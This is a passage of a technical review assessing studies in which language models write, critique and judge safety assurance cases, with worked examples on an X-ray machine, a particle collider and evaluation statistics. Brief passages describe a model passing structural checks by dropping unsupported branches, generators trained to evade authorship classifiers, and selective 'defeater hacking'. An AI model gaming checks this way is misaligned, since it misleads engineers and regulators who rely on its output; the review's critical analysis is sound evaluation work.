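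These are the averages for the generated cases from the two earlier studies:

| Source of the cases | Node recall | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Odu | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the models capture the content of human-written cases more reliably than their structure, but the evidence about content is weak. Without a minimum similarity for matching elements, node recall is 1 whenever the generated case has at least as many elements as the reference, regardless of their content. The cases from Sivakumar and colleagues average 16 elements and their references 11.5, which would explain a recall of 0.99. Odu's cases average 17 elements and their references 24, a ratio of 0.71, close to the reported recall of 0.75.

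The evidence about structure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o added the links to the generated cases afterwards, so a wrong link may be an error by the model that wrote the case or by GPT-4o. To separate the two, Ikhwantri and Marijan could remove the links from the human-written cases, have GPT-4o restore them in the same way and compare the result with the originals. If GPT-4o recovered only half of the original links, an F1 of 0.50 for a generated case would look quite good. Odu's cases may also score higher partly because most of their prompts included a pattern that specified many of the links.

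The published formula for edge recall divides by the number of links in the generated case, as the formula for edge precision does. This is probably a printing error, since precision and recall would then always be equal, and the reported values differ.

### Telling human and generated cases apart

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained classifiers to tell whether a person or a model had written a case. They used graph neural networks, which combine the text of each element with information about its neighbors. The F1 is about 0.94 in the abstract, but 0.96 to 0.98 in the detailed results for the main models.

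These scores are less impressive than they look because the test set contains 61 generated cases and only 11 human ones. A program that always answered "generated" would have an F1 of 0.92. Accuracy shows the difference more clearly, since the best classifiers made two mistakes in 72 cases and this program would make 11.

The classifiers may have learned something other than authorship. At least 23 of the 30 human cases used for training must be drone trees, which have no generated counterparts, so a classifier could do well by recognising drones. Ikhwantri and Marijan's analysis suggests that the classifiers relied more on the text of the elements than on the links. They also warn that the classifiers may have picked up traces of the prompt that GPT-4o used to add the links. A fairer test would leave out the drone trees, but then only seven human cases would remain.

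Their experiments on predicting links have the same weakness. One network, UniGraph, was tested on predicting whether two elements of a human-written case were connected. After training on human cases, it gave a real link a higher score than a false one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training only on generated cases, it did so 67% of the time. The drop may mean that generated arguments connect their elements differently, but it may also come from training on GSN cases and testing on a set that included drone trees.

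Even a perfect authorship classifier wouldn't measure quality. It would correctly label the X-ray case "human" despite the unsupported claim about causes, and a generated case "generated" even if every step were sound. Ikhwantri and Marijan don't claim that their classifier measures quality. They propose using it to flag generated cases for closer inspection, which is sensible if an author hasn't disclosed the use of a model.

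They also suggest training a model to produce cases that the classifier can't distinguish from human ones. This could make generated cases harder to flag without making them any sounder. A model could learn to use fewer strategies or vary its wording and still cite the wrong test report.

### A well-formed case with a missing cause

A regulator can learn little from a structural check, as the X-ray case shows. If someone again deletes G3, the timer interlock claim, and its two items of evidence, six elements and five links remain. The identifiers are still unique, the links are legal and every claim has support, so the case passes all the checks it passed before. But the claim that all causes of overradiation have been eliminated now depends on the software alone, and the case no longer covers timer failure.

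If the engineers had kept G3 but found no evidence for it, the tool would have reported an error until they marked the claim as undeveloped. The tool therefore reports a visible gap but misses one hidden by deleting the claim. This matters if developers train or select models by how many checks their output passes, because a model can pass by dropping any branch it can't support.

Comparing the argument with a reference case works only slightly better. If the program pairs each remaining element with its original, node recall falls to 6/9, or 0.67. But edge F1 is 1.00, because the calculation leaves out links to unpaired elements.

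A program could detect a missing hazard if the author supplied a list of hazards to check against. SCSC's guidance on templates includes an example table of the hazards to which each piece of aircraft software may contribute. It lists three for the brake control software and two for the fuel control software, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion. A program could confirm that the argument has a branch for every hazard in the table. A similar table for BlueROV2 might show how many copies of G3 its case needs.

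For the X-ray machine, the list would contain faulty software and a faulty interlock, so the program would detect that G3 was missing. It would still pass a case that left out calibration errors if nobody had put them on the list.

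## Defeaters as a test of the argument

A reviewer who asks what could make the argument wrong might notice that the X-ray case ignores calibration errors. Each answer to that question is a defeater, a reason to doubt some part of the argument. Since 2024, several teams have used defeaters to test language models, mostly by asking a model to attack a human-written argument.

### Three kinds of defeater

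Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, take their definitions from Eliminative Argumentation, a notation in which engineers build confidence in a claim by raising doubts about it and removing them. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, and an undermining defeater is a reason why evidence might be unreliable. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from premises to conclusion, so the premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. The X-ray case is open to all three:

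| Kind | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | G3, "Timer interlock operating correctly" | Unless a relay in the interlock sticks and the exposure continues |
| Undermining | Sn2, the software's "Testing results" | But the tests ran on an earlier version of the software |
| Undercutting | The step from G2 and G3 to G1 | Unless a technician calibrates the beam wrongly |

If the relay sticks, G3 is false. A calibration error exposes passengers to too much radiation but leaves G2 and G3 true, because the software and the interlock both work as intended. Engineers can therefore answer the first defeater by testing the relay, but to answer the second they have to add a branch about calibration to the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a defeater as a recorded doubt that engineers develop into a small argument,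 which either confirms or refutes the doubt.

### Scoring the critic or scoring the case

Researchers can count how many known defeaters a model finds in someone else's argument, which measures the model's skill as a critic. They can also count how many defeaters a generated argument already answers, which measures the quality of the argument. The two are easy to confuse because both produce a percentage of defeaters, but a model that is good at finding defeaters in the collider case may still write arguments that leave many unanswered.

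The experiments below all measure the model as a critic. Nobody seems to have scored machine-generated cases by the defeaters they answer, though similar figures exist for cases written by people. In Duan and colleagues' sample figures for the X-ray machine, reviewers had resolved 16 of 30 doubts about the evidence. The collider case contains 105 potential defeaters, and ten doubts are described as exposing unmitigated risks. If both counts use the same definition, the case answers 95 of 105, or 90%.

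A figure like that depends on who raised the doubts. The collider team wrote both the argument and the doubts about it, so a less careful team could have reached 100% by raising only doubts it could answer. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) call this "defeater hacking", which means leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters to make a case look robust. To score a generated case fairly, researchers would need a list of defeaters from someone else, ideally written before the model produced anything.

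Suppose an outside reviewer lists five doubts about the X-ray machine: faulty software, a failed interlock, a calibration error, a specification that permits too high a dose, and tests on the wrong version of the software. The X-ray case has branches for only the first two, so it answers at most 2 of 5. A generated case that added a calibration claim supported by inspection records could answer 3 of 5. One that only added the sentence "Calibration errors have been considered" would mention the doubt without answering it, so doubts mentioned and doubts answered need separate counts.

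### Coverage of a known list

The usual score for a critic is coverage, which is recall over a reference list of defeaters. Someone compares the model's objections with the list and labels each listed defeater a complete match, a partial match or no match. With N defeaters on the list, C complete matches and P partial ones:

```
strict coverage  = C / N
lenient coverage = (C + P) / N
```

In one fragment of the collider case, for example, the claim is that the Beam Interlock System will pass on the loss of its permission signal in less than 100 microseconds. The engineers listed four defeaters for this claim. The objections in the middle column are invented.

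| Listed defeater | Model's objection | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the beam loop interferes with the signal | None | None |
| Transmission is too slow (100 microseconds or more) | The signal takes too long | Complete |
| The interlock controller's power fails | The controller loses power | Complete |
| The controller does not receive the beam loss signal within 70 microseconds | The beam monitor never sends a signal | Partial |
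| Not on the list | An operator has bypassed the interlock for maintenance | |

Strict coverage is 2/4, or 0.50, and lenient coverage is 3/4, or 0.75. The gap comes from one judgement about whether a signal that is never sent is the same problem as one that arrives late. If a study reports only one figure, readers have to guess how the assessors handled such cases.

The second match is too easy. The claim is that transmission takes less than 100 microseconds, and the listed defeater is that it doesn't. A model could find this defeater by adding "unless" and "not" to the claim, without knowing anything about particle accelerators. Gohar and colleagues complain in *Defeater Cards* that several defeaters in the literature are basically of the form "Unless it doesn't work." If the reference list includes such entries, a model gets credit for restating the claim.

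Graydon and Lehman describe a study that used this kind of matching on the collider case. A model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions, and human assessors labelled the matches as complete, partial or none. The study reported that the model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters", which is a strict coverage above 0.50. The study appears to be CoDefeater (2024), an early attempt by Gohar's group to find defeaters with language models.

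The same group gives a second CoDefeater example in a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). A small drone's battery charge must be "sufficient to complete the flight", and the defeater is that the battery monitor may be uncalibrated. This is a better test than the 100-microsecond one because the claim doesn't mention the monitor, so a model has to supply it. Rohlinger and colleagues call CoDefeater's success preliminary, and Gohar and colleagues themselves list narrow scope and hallucination among the weaknesses of using models this way.

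Coverage of more than half is hard to interpret without knowing how many objections the model made. Adding objections can raise coverage but never lower it, so a model that produced 500 would probably cover more of the list than one that produced 50, while giving engineers ten times as much to read. Coverage figures are comparable only if the models had the same limit on the number of objections.

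### GPT-4 Turbo on nine fragments

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues first checked whether a model knew the notation, as others had done with GSN. In January 2024 they asked GPT-4 Turbo, then a recent OpenAI model, 22 questions about Eliminative Argumentation. Two researchers graded the answers, again from 1 (best) to 5. The average grade was 1.40, with the best grades for structure (1.13) and the worst for the meaning of the elements (1.78).

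In a follow-up, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave the model nine fragments of real arguments with the defeaters removed. Eight came from the collider case and one from an air traffic control case, whose claim is that no two aircraft in an airspace share an identification code for longer than a tolerable interval. The prompts explained the three kinds of defeater and told the model to examine each element step by step. Some also included an example, background on the system, or both.

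The team compared the output with the original defeaters using the same kinds of text measures as Odu's team. Two assessors also rated the output's reasonability on the usual five-point scale, where 1 is best.

| Prompt | Fuzzy match | BLEU | Cosine | Reasonability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither example nor background | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background only | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
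| Both | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The prompt with neither addition got the highest fuzzy match and by far the worst reasonability rating. Its cosine is almost the same as that of the best-rated prompt, although their ratings differ by 1.78 points on a five-point scale. This is possibly because a defeater repeats much of the claim it attacks, so an empty objection can share many words with a good one. BLEU did better, ordering five of the six pairs of prompts as the assessors did. This is weak evidence because it rests on only four averages, and the example may have both taught the model the expected phrasing and improved its ideas.

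A good score for knowledge of the notation clearly didn't carry over to finding reasonable defeaters. The assessors considered the defeaters from the best of the four prompts moderately reasonable on average. Adding background information to a prompt that already contained an example made the results worse, and the study includes no explanation for this.

These scores measure how closely the output matches the wording of the list, not its coverage of the listed defeaters, so a model could find three of four defeaters in its own words and still get a low score. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 Turbo may have seen some of the fragments in training, since both source papers appeared in 2023. They converted the fragments into a new text format to reduce this risk, but kept the original sentences.

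### Objections that aren't on the list

Precision is the share of a model's objections that are good, and it is much harder to measure than coverage. In the collider example, the invented model made four objections. Two fully matched the reference list, one partially matched it, and one, about an operator bypassing the interlock, wasn't on it. That last objection is an error if CERN's procedures make a bypass impossible, but it is the most valuable of the four if they allow one and the engineers forgot it. The reference list doesn't show which is true, so precision could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1, depending on how assessors treat the partial match and the unlisted objection.

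Treating every unlisted objection as an error would be reasonable only if the list were complete. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* notes that Eliminative Argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will identify every relevant defeater. The main reason to use a model is to find defeaters that engineers missed, so penalising it for finding them would defeat the purpose.

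Some evidence suggests that models and people find different defeaters. In a study by Viger's team, eight practitioners used a model's suggestions while developing assurance cases. About 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If the researchers had used the practitioners' own defeaters as the reference list, they would have counted that 30% as mistakes.

The alternative is to ask people who know the system to judge each objection. Viger's team asked the developers of the cruise control and collider cases to judge GPT-4's defeaters, and the developers confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. In the study with practitioners, participants added about 32% of the suggestions to their cases. These are the closest available figures to a precision score. At these rates, an engineer would read three or four objections to find one worth using.

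The other 75% weren't necessarily false. A developer might reject an objection because it is trivial, or because another branch already answers it. Developers know the system best, but they also have a motive to reject doubts about their own work. An outside expert could check a sample of the rejected objections to find out how much this motive affected the results.

Viger argues that a hallucinated defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence, and so leads to excess caution instead of danger. This holds for a single objection that an engineer reads and considers, but it is less clear for a long list, because someone who has dismissed three useless objections may dismiss the fourth too quickly. Weak objections can also create false confidence if a company reports that its case has survived 170 challenges.

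### What, where and why

The study of the cruise control and collider cases also tried to measure the quality of each defeater directly. Viger's team prompted GPT-4 in three ways: with background information, with generic doubts and with context-specific challenges. The prompts covered nine argument fragments and yielded 172 defeaters by Rohlinger and colleagues' breakdown, or 171 by Viger's own count. Two reviewers working with domain experts scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater separately, giving a part 0 if it was absent or non-compliant, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

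One defeater for the cruise control case concerns the radar and machine learning system, which is a black box in the argument. Its "what" is only that the system's effectiveness is uncertain, so it scored 1. Its "where" scored 0 because it doesn't include a particular claim. Its "why" is that engineers can't predict or prevent failures in a system whose workings they haven't analyzed, which scored 2.

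The scale rules out objections that nobody could act on. Viger's example is the defeater "there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere", which is true of any argument. A more useful defeater is that the case doesn't consider incorrect inputs from the car's sensors, so the test objectives behind a named claim may be incomplete. An engineer can check the test plan for this.

Of the 171 defeaters, about 89 (52%) gave concrete information in all three parts, and only about 5% contained hallucinations that nobody could repair, such as irrelevant or incoherent text. Viger describes this informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and the results support that. Developers confirmed about 43 defeaters (25%), so even if all of those were fully concrete, about 46 concrete ones went unconfirmed. The scoring is also inexact, because the reviewers often disagreed, especially about the "why".

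A specific objection can also be wrong about the system. One objection to G3 in the X-ray case might be that the interlock's backup battery may be flat, which would prevent the timer from ending the exposure during a power cut. This objection includes a flaw, a claim and a mechanism, so a reviewer who didn't know the machine could give it 2, 2 and 2. But it is worthless if the interlock has no battery. A reassurance can contain a similar error. In Viger's example, a model reassures an engineer that a car's infrared sensors let it brake safely at night, but the car has no infrared sensors.

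The scale doesn't measure how serious a defeater is, either. A risk that would wreck the accelerator and a missing date on a test report can both score 2 on all three parts. The template in *Defeater Cards* has fields for this. In one of Gohar and colleagues' examples, a drone's sensors disagree in mixed visibility, and its collision avoidance system switches between "avoid" and "ignore". The card lists the severity as moderate to high, records that the problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions, and marks it as open (unresolved). A reader can use those entries to decide what to fix first.

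Coverage could also weight defeaters by severity. In the collider example, the invented model missed damage to the beam loop. If that defeater counted five times as much as each of the others, strict coverage would fall from 2/4 to 2/8. Experts would have to choose the weights and may disagree about them, but weighting all defeaters equally is also a judgement about severity, and probably a worse one.

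### Failures that hazard analysis should already find

Graydon and Lehman raise a more basic objection. They accept that defeaters are meant to undermine an argument or rebut its conclusion, but observe that some published examples are failure conditions, such as a power failure, or contributions to them. Engineers already have methods for finding those, including fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis, which works forwards from each component's possible faults. Graydon and Lehman ask whether searching for defeaters adds to these methods or replaces them, and, if it replaces them, whether it is as effective.

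The reference list that Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues used shows how large the overlap can be. All 20 of its defeaters describe something going wrong in the equipment or its operation, such as a damaged cable, a lost power connection or a communications error. None describes a flaw in a test report or an analysis. Two are labelled "undermining", but both concern magnets that fail to activate. The prompts also encouraged defeaters of this kind. The example defeater, for a claim that a light turns on, was "Unless the bulb is defective", and the collider fragment in the study's sample input already includes a step covering "a set of foreseeable failure modes".

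Gohar and colleagues maintain that defeaters differ from the results of fault tree analysis because defeaters target weaknesses in the argument. In their taxonomy, they sorted defeaters from ten papers into seven categories, and some fit that description well. The logical fallacies category includes inferring that every part of a drone works because the drone flew, and the validity of evidence category includes a wind limit based on tests that left out turbulence. But the contextual defeaters category includes problems that any competent hazard analysis should find, such as a battery that comes loose in flight and a pilot who miscalculates the length of a mission.

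The same failure can be both a hazard and a reason to doubt an argument. One of the 20 defeaters is that communications between the collider's subsystems might fail. A hazard analysis should list this possibility, which also undercuts any step from "each subsystem works" to "the whole system works". The calibration error in the X-ray case is another example. A thorough hazard analysis would find it, and a reviewer would notice that no branch of the argument deals with it. But the objection that the tests ran on an old version of the software is not about a failure of the machine, so a list of component faults would not contain it.

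A high coverage score may therefore show mainly that a model is good at listing ways hardware can break. Whether that is useful depends on the engineers' existing hazard analysis. If the analysis is thorough, they gain little from being told that the power might fail. Such objections could be valuable where the analysis has gaps, but improving it may be the better remedy.

Researchers could measure the added value by removing the defeaters already in the hazard analysis from the reference list. Suppose a model finds 16 of 20 defeaters, a coverage of 0.80. If the hazard analysis had already identified 15 of the 20, and the model found 14 of those, it found only two of the other five, so its coverage of previously unrecorded defeaters would be 0.40. Reporting coverage by type would also help. The list of 20 has 16 rebutting defeaters, two undermining and two undercutting, so a model could also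 reach 0.80 by finding all the rebutting ones and missing every defeater aimed at the evidence or the reasoning.

Even then, it may be better to compare engineers using a model with engineers using a checklist than with engineers working unaided. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if a model has learned common patterns of defeaters, people could get the same patterns from a checklist, and Gohar and colleagues offer their taxonomy as such a checklist. A trial could give one group of engineers the checklist and another a model, allow both the same time with a case they hadn't seen, and have outside experts judge which group found more serious doubts that the hazard analysis had missed.

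## Language models and trained classifiers as judges

Checking an argument's reasoning requires people who know the system, and their time is scarce. Researchers have tried to automate this work by asking a language model to review an assurance case and by training a classifier to sort good defeaters from poor ones. A classifier is a program that learns from scored examples how to score new ones.

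### Turning the review steps into prompts

In November 2025 Yu and colleagues based a set of prompts on the four GSN review steps: argument comprehension, well-formedness, expressive sufficiency, and argument criticism and defeat. Each prompt explains GSN, describes one step, and includes a human-written case in structured prose. The model must score the case from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect) and suggest improvements.

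The plain version of the prompt contains nothing else. A structured version adds a procedure in which the model fills in three short forms for every problem it finds. For the X-ray case, a good entry might look like this:

```
Issue(C1, Identified all causes of overradiation)
Description(I1, C1, Nothing shows that the list of causes is complete)
Suggest(I1, C1, Make C1 a goal and cite a record of the search for causes)
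```

The structured prompt for well-formedness also includes an instruction to identify duplicate labels, and the one for argument criticism includes an instruction to identify defeaters. A third version adds another human-written case and a manual review of it as an example.

Yu and colleagues gave these prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed each of four cases five times for every combination of the four steps and three versions, for a total of 960 reviews. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are a baseline rather than a guide to what current models can do.

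### Similar averages, almost no agreement

The published averages for each model, step and prompt version all lie between 2.5 and 3.75, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a shared verdict of "moderately correct". But some models were stricter than others. With the plain prompts, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.61 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.59, nearly a full point worse for the same cases. GPT-4.1's average also rose to 3.25 with the structured prompts, perhaps because a model that has to list problems will report more of them, real or invented.

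The average scores also differ little between review steps. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt version, the averages for the four steps lie within 0.4 of each other. One might expect bigger gaps, since an argument can be well-formed but unsound. Averaging over four cases could have hidden them, or the scores at every step may reflect the same overall judgment of the case.

To find out whether the models agreed about individual cases, Yu and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance, but it works with more than two raters. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of raters who gave the same score:

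```
P_i   = agreeing pairs of raters on item i / all pairs of raters
P     = average of P_i over all items
P_e   = Σ p_j²
kappa = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)
```

Here p_j is the share of all scores that equal j, so P_e is the agreement expected if the raters assigned scores at random in these proportions.

Suppose four models give one case the scores 3, 3, 3 and 4, and another case 3, 3, 4 and 4. Three of the six pairs of models agree on the first case and two on the second, so P, the average share of pairs that agree, is 5/12, or 0.42. Five of the eight scores are 3s and three are 4s, so P_e, the agreement expected by chance, is (5/8)² + (3/8)², or 0.53. Kappa is then −0.24, even though no two scores differ by more than a point.

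In the experiment, kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across the 12 combinations of step and prompt version, and nine of the values were negative. With four raters, the lowest possible kappa is −1/3, rather than the −1 that Yu and colleagues give, so −0.16 is about halfway from zero to the minimum. But the values scatter around zero and each is based on only four cases, so the safest reading is that the models agreed about as often as expected by chance.

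Some of this disagreement must come from differences in how strictly the models score. If DeepSeek-R1 scored every case one point higher than GPT-4.1, their scores would never match, even if they ranked the cases identically. Fleiss' kappa also treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference. And the four cases may be similar in quality, which would leave few real differences for the models to detect. A rank correlation between each pair of models would help separate these explanations.

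Clegg and colleagues suggest using several automated judges and calling in a person when the judges disagree. With kappas this low, a person would have to look at nearly everything. Judges that agree could still be wrong, because models trained on much the same text may all fail to detect the same missing cause of overradiation.

### What the reviews were like

Scores are only part of a review, and an engineer may get more from the comments. Yu and colleagues had people rate the reviews, again from 1 (best) to 5, on three qualities. Informativeness is how concretely a review explains the problems and their remedies, coherence is how free it is of hallucinations, and usefulness is how much it would help the author of the case. These are the averages over all four models and all four steps:

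| Prompt | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.19 | 2.56 | 3.92 |
| Structured | 1.53 | 2.30 | 3.01 |
| Structured, with example | 1.39 | 2.35 | 3.12 |

The structured prompts improved informativeness by well over 1.5 points but coherence by only about a quarter of a point. The forms require an element, a problem and a remedy, and a review that contains all three will usually count as informative, whether or not the problem is real. Usefulness is closer to what an engineer wants, but it averaged only about 3, or "moderately useful", even with the structured prompts.

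Yu and colleagues conclude that the version with an example works best, but its average over the three qualities and four models is 2.29, compared with 2.28 for the structured version without an example. The example helped DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini slightly, made GPT-4o slightly worse, and made no difference to GPT-4.1.

Two co-authors first scored a random sample separately and met several times to agree on guidelines. One of them then produced all of these ratings alone, giving 2,880 scores for 960 reviews. The paper doesn't report how closely their sample scores agreed, so readers can't tell how different the table would look if the other co-author had done the rating. This uncertainty matters more for DeepSeek-R1's narrow lead over GPT-4.1 than for large differences, such as the one in informativeness.

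Usefulness also varied by step. With the structured prompts, the models were most helpful at reviewing well-formedness, which ordinary software can largely do already. Those reviews averaged 2.19, compared with 3.2 to 3.4 for the other three steps. The models did worst on expressive sufficiency, partly because they flagged problems with documents that the cases cited but the models hadn't received. Yu and colleagues treat these comments as mistakes, but a human reviewer with the same material might have made them too. Giving the models the documents would be a fairer test.

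The sample of argument criticism is not very impressive. In a safety case for Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system, two claims rest on the same operational testing logs. DeepSeek-R1's defeater is that the logs may not support both claims if they don't cover both design and operation comprehensively. The model correctly identified that the claims share evidence, which is worth checking. But its objection amounts to a tautology, that inadequate evidence is inadequate, and it had no logs to read, so it couldn't assess whether they were adequate.

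### Defects that the researchers already knew about

Yu and colleagues explain that they couldn't calculate precision or recall because no public set of correct reviews exists. They did have some correct answers to check against, though, because the infusion pump and messaging server cases both contain duplicate labels and goals with nothing beneath them, which a correct review would point out.

In the pump case, five labels, G3 to G7, each appear on more than one element. One of GPT-4.1's reviews listed all five. In general, the models found at least half of the duplicates but not reliably all of them, whereas a short script would find every one. The models also missed some of the undeveloped goals.

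The duplicate labels also led to a mistaken objection. One element labelled G3 is the claim that the engineers have mitigated overinfusion (too much of the drug), and it has no support. The other G3 is about underinfusion and does have support, including evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly objected to the overinfusion claim. Gemini objected to both, apparently because it confused the two elements. An engineer who trusted Gemini's review would look for evidence that was already in the case.

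GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 could spot elements with non-standard labels with the plain prompt, but sometimes missed them with the structured one. Giving a model a list of things to look for may make it more likely to miss anything that isn't on the list.

Researchers could extend this answer key by damaging cases on purpose. In the X-ray case, they could swap the fault tree analysis with the formal verification results, or delete the timer interlock claim and its evidence. The judge would then review the original and the damaged copy. A useful judge should score the damaged copy worse and describe the damage. This would also provide cases of clearly different quality, which the agreement statistics require. The original doesn't have to be perfect, since the test depends only on the difference between the two copies.

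### Training a classifier on defeaters

Rohlinger and colleagues automated a narrower task in work first presented at a 2025 conference. They used a classifier to try to predict the scores that two reviewers gave to the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater in the study by Viger's team.

BERT first turns the text of a defeater into 768 numbers. A simple classifier uses these numbers to estimate how likely each score is. A second classifier then combines the estimates with four features taken from the diagram of the case:

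- whether the defeater refers to a particular element
- how similar its text is to that element
- how similar it is to the text on the path from the top claim down to that element
- how similar it is, on average, to all the elements in the case

This applies to "what" and "why". For "where", a program searches for references such as "Child Claims 5000" and gives a 0 if it finds none, even if the text accurately describes the location in ordinary words.

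The training data are 32 defeaters for cruise control and 42 for the collider. The two reviewers gave the same "what" and "why" scores to all but three of these, which Rohlinger and colleagues added because some scores were rare. The test data are 42 defeaters for cruise control and 50 for the collider, and the reviewers disagreed about at least one of the two scores for most of them. It is sensible to train on agreed scores because they are less likely to be mistakes, but the disputed test defeaters have no agreed answer to compare the predictions with.

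### Where the F1 of 0.84 comes from

Rohlinger and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.84. They calculate F1 for each of the three scores and weight the results by how often each score occurs. They describe this as a match against both reviewers, but a prediction must have counted as correct if it matched either one. For the cruise control "why" scores, the main classifier has a recall of 0.92 overall, 0.50 against reviewer 1 and 0.56 against reviewer 2. With this weighting, recall is the share of correct predictions, so the overall figure couldn't be higher than 0.50 if a prediction had to match both reviewers.

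Counting a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer's score makes the test very easy. Neither reviewer gave any defeater in the test set a 0 for "what" or "why", so whenever they disagreed, one gave a 1 and the other a 2, and the classifier could predict either. It can be wrong only when it predicts a 0 or when the reviewers agreed on the score.

A program that always answered 2 would fail only where both reviewers gave a 1. The published counts and kappas imply that this happened for 13 of 184 scores. The program would therefore be right 93% of the time and have an F1 of about 0.89, which is better than the classifier's 0.84. The trained classifier isn't very different from this program, since it gave a 2 in 169 of the 184 cases. (The paper's tables don't match each other exactly, so small differences mean little.)

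Measured against one reviewer at a time, the classifier's F1 ranges from 0.43 to 0.69 and averages 0.53. The program that always answers 2 would average about 0.47, so the classifier has learned only a little. Disagreement between reviewers limits how well any method could do. The reviewers agreed on just 69 of the 184 scores, and when two reviewers disagree, a prediction can match only one of them. Even an ideal classifier would match a given reviewer about 69% of the time on average.

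The second main result is that the classifier improved agreement by about 40%. On the test set, the two reviewers' kappa for the cruise control "why" scores is −0.50, while the classifier's kappas with them are −0.09 and 0.10. But Rohlinger and colleagues had moved defeaters on which the reviewers agreed into the training set, so the two agreed on only 11 of the 42 "why" scores left in the test set (26%). Chance agreement depends only on how often each reviewer used each score. It stayed at about 51%, so the reviewers' kappa had to be negative.

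The classifier did about as well as a coin toss would have. Coin tosses are independent of the reviewers' scores, so their expected kappa with each reviewer is 0, which is also an improvement on −0.50. The classifier was clearly better than chance only on the cruise control "what" scores, where its kappa was 0.34 with both reviewers. On the other three sets of scores, its kappas were between −0.09 and 0.10.

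A better test would hold back some of the defeaters on which the reviewers agreed and check whether the classifier could predict their scores. Training on the cruise control case and testing on the collider would also show whether the method works on a new system. With only 74 training examples, the results would be rough, but the predictions could be checked against the reviewers' agreed scores. The test would still cover only how specific a defeater is, not whether it is true, because a classifier of this kind cannot determine facts such as whether the interlock has a battery.

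### Newer models and safety research proposals

The models in these experiments are old. The strongest models now beat experts at some research tasks where a program can measure the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 could reach the best expert's score on AI experiments with less than half the computing power. Judging written plans has turned out to be harder.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

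The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher who set the answers in 60% of pairs. The weakest model did so in about 41%, and guessing would give 50%. Other researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten points, so Fable 5 is only narrowly better than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more computing effort per pair.

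Every other frontier model in the test, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, scored within two standard deviations of chance, so the results don't show that any of them does better than guessing.

The researchers whose judgements form the answer key agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs before discussion, which is hardly better than the models. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, and higher still when Baig and colleagues kept only large differences in score. The 77% figure for people therefore applies only to the clearest pairs. Transcripts of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, 23% because the researchers expected different experimental results, and 21% because they valued importance,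 novelty and feasibility differently.

These results don't transfer directly to assurance cases, because choosing between research proposals is a different task from reviewing an argument. A proposal is good if the research will turn out to be worthwhile, which nobody knows yet, and researchers can reasonably want different things from it. An assurance argument makes claims about a system that already has a design and usually test results, so some of its claims are factual, such as whether the tests ran on the current version of the software. In that respect, reviewing an argument should be easier to do well and easier to grade.

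Judging an assurance argument is harder in other ways. A judge comparing two proposals has both in front of it and only has to pick one. A reviewer of the X-ray case has to notice that something is missing, such as any mention of calibration, and then decide whether that matters. The reviewer also has to give a verdict on a single case, because knowing that one draft is better than another doesn't help a regulator if both leave out the same hazard. TASTE is therefore a reason not to assume that a model that writes good research plans can also judge them, but it can't replace a test on assurance arguments.

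### Order, wording and length

TASTE also revealed a sensitivity to order that could affect reviews of assurance cases. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. An engineer who asks a model to choose between two drafts should therefore ask again with the order reversed, and distrust the answer if it changes.

The models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. They were instructed not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but their written justifications suggest that they chose on this basis in 42% of pairs where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. A judge of assurance arguments could similarly reward a case for addressing its top claim,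 with a section on every expected topic, even when the evidence doesn't establish that claim.

Examples of earlier judgements helped some models in TASTE but not others. Some models picked up crude rules from them, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This may be why the single example that Yu and colleagues picked at random made so little difference in their experiment.

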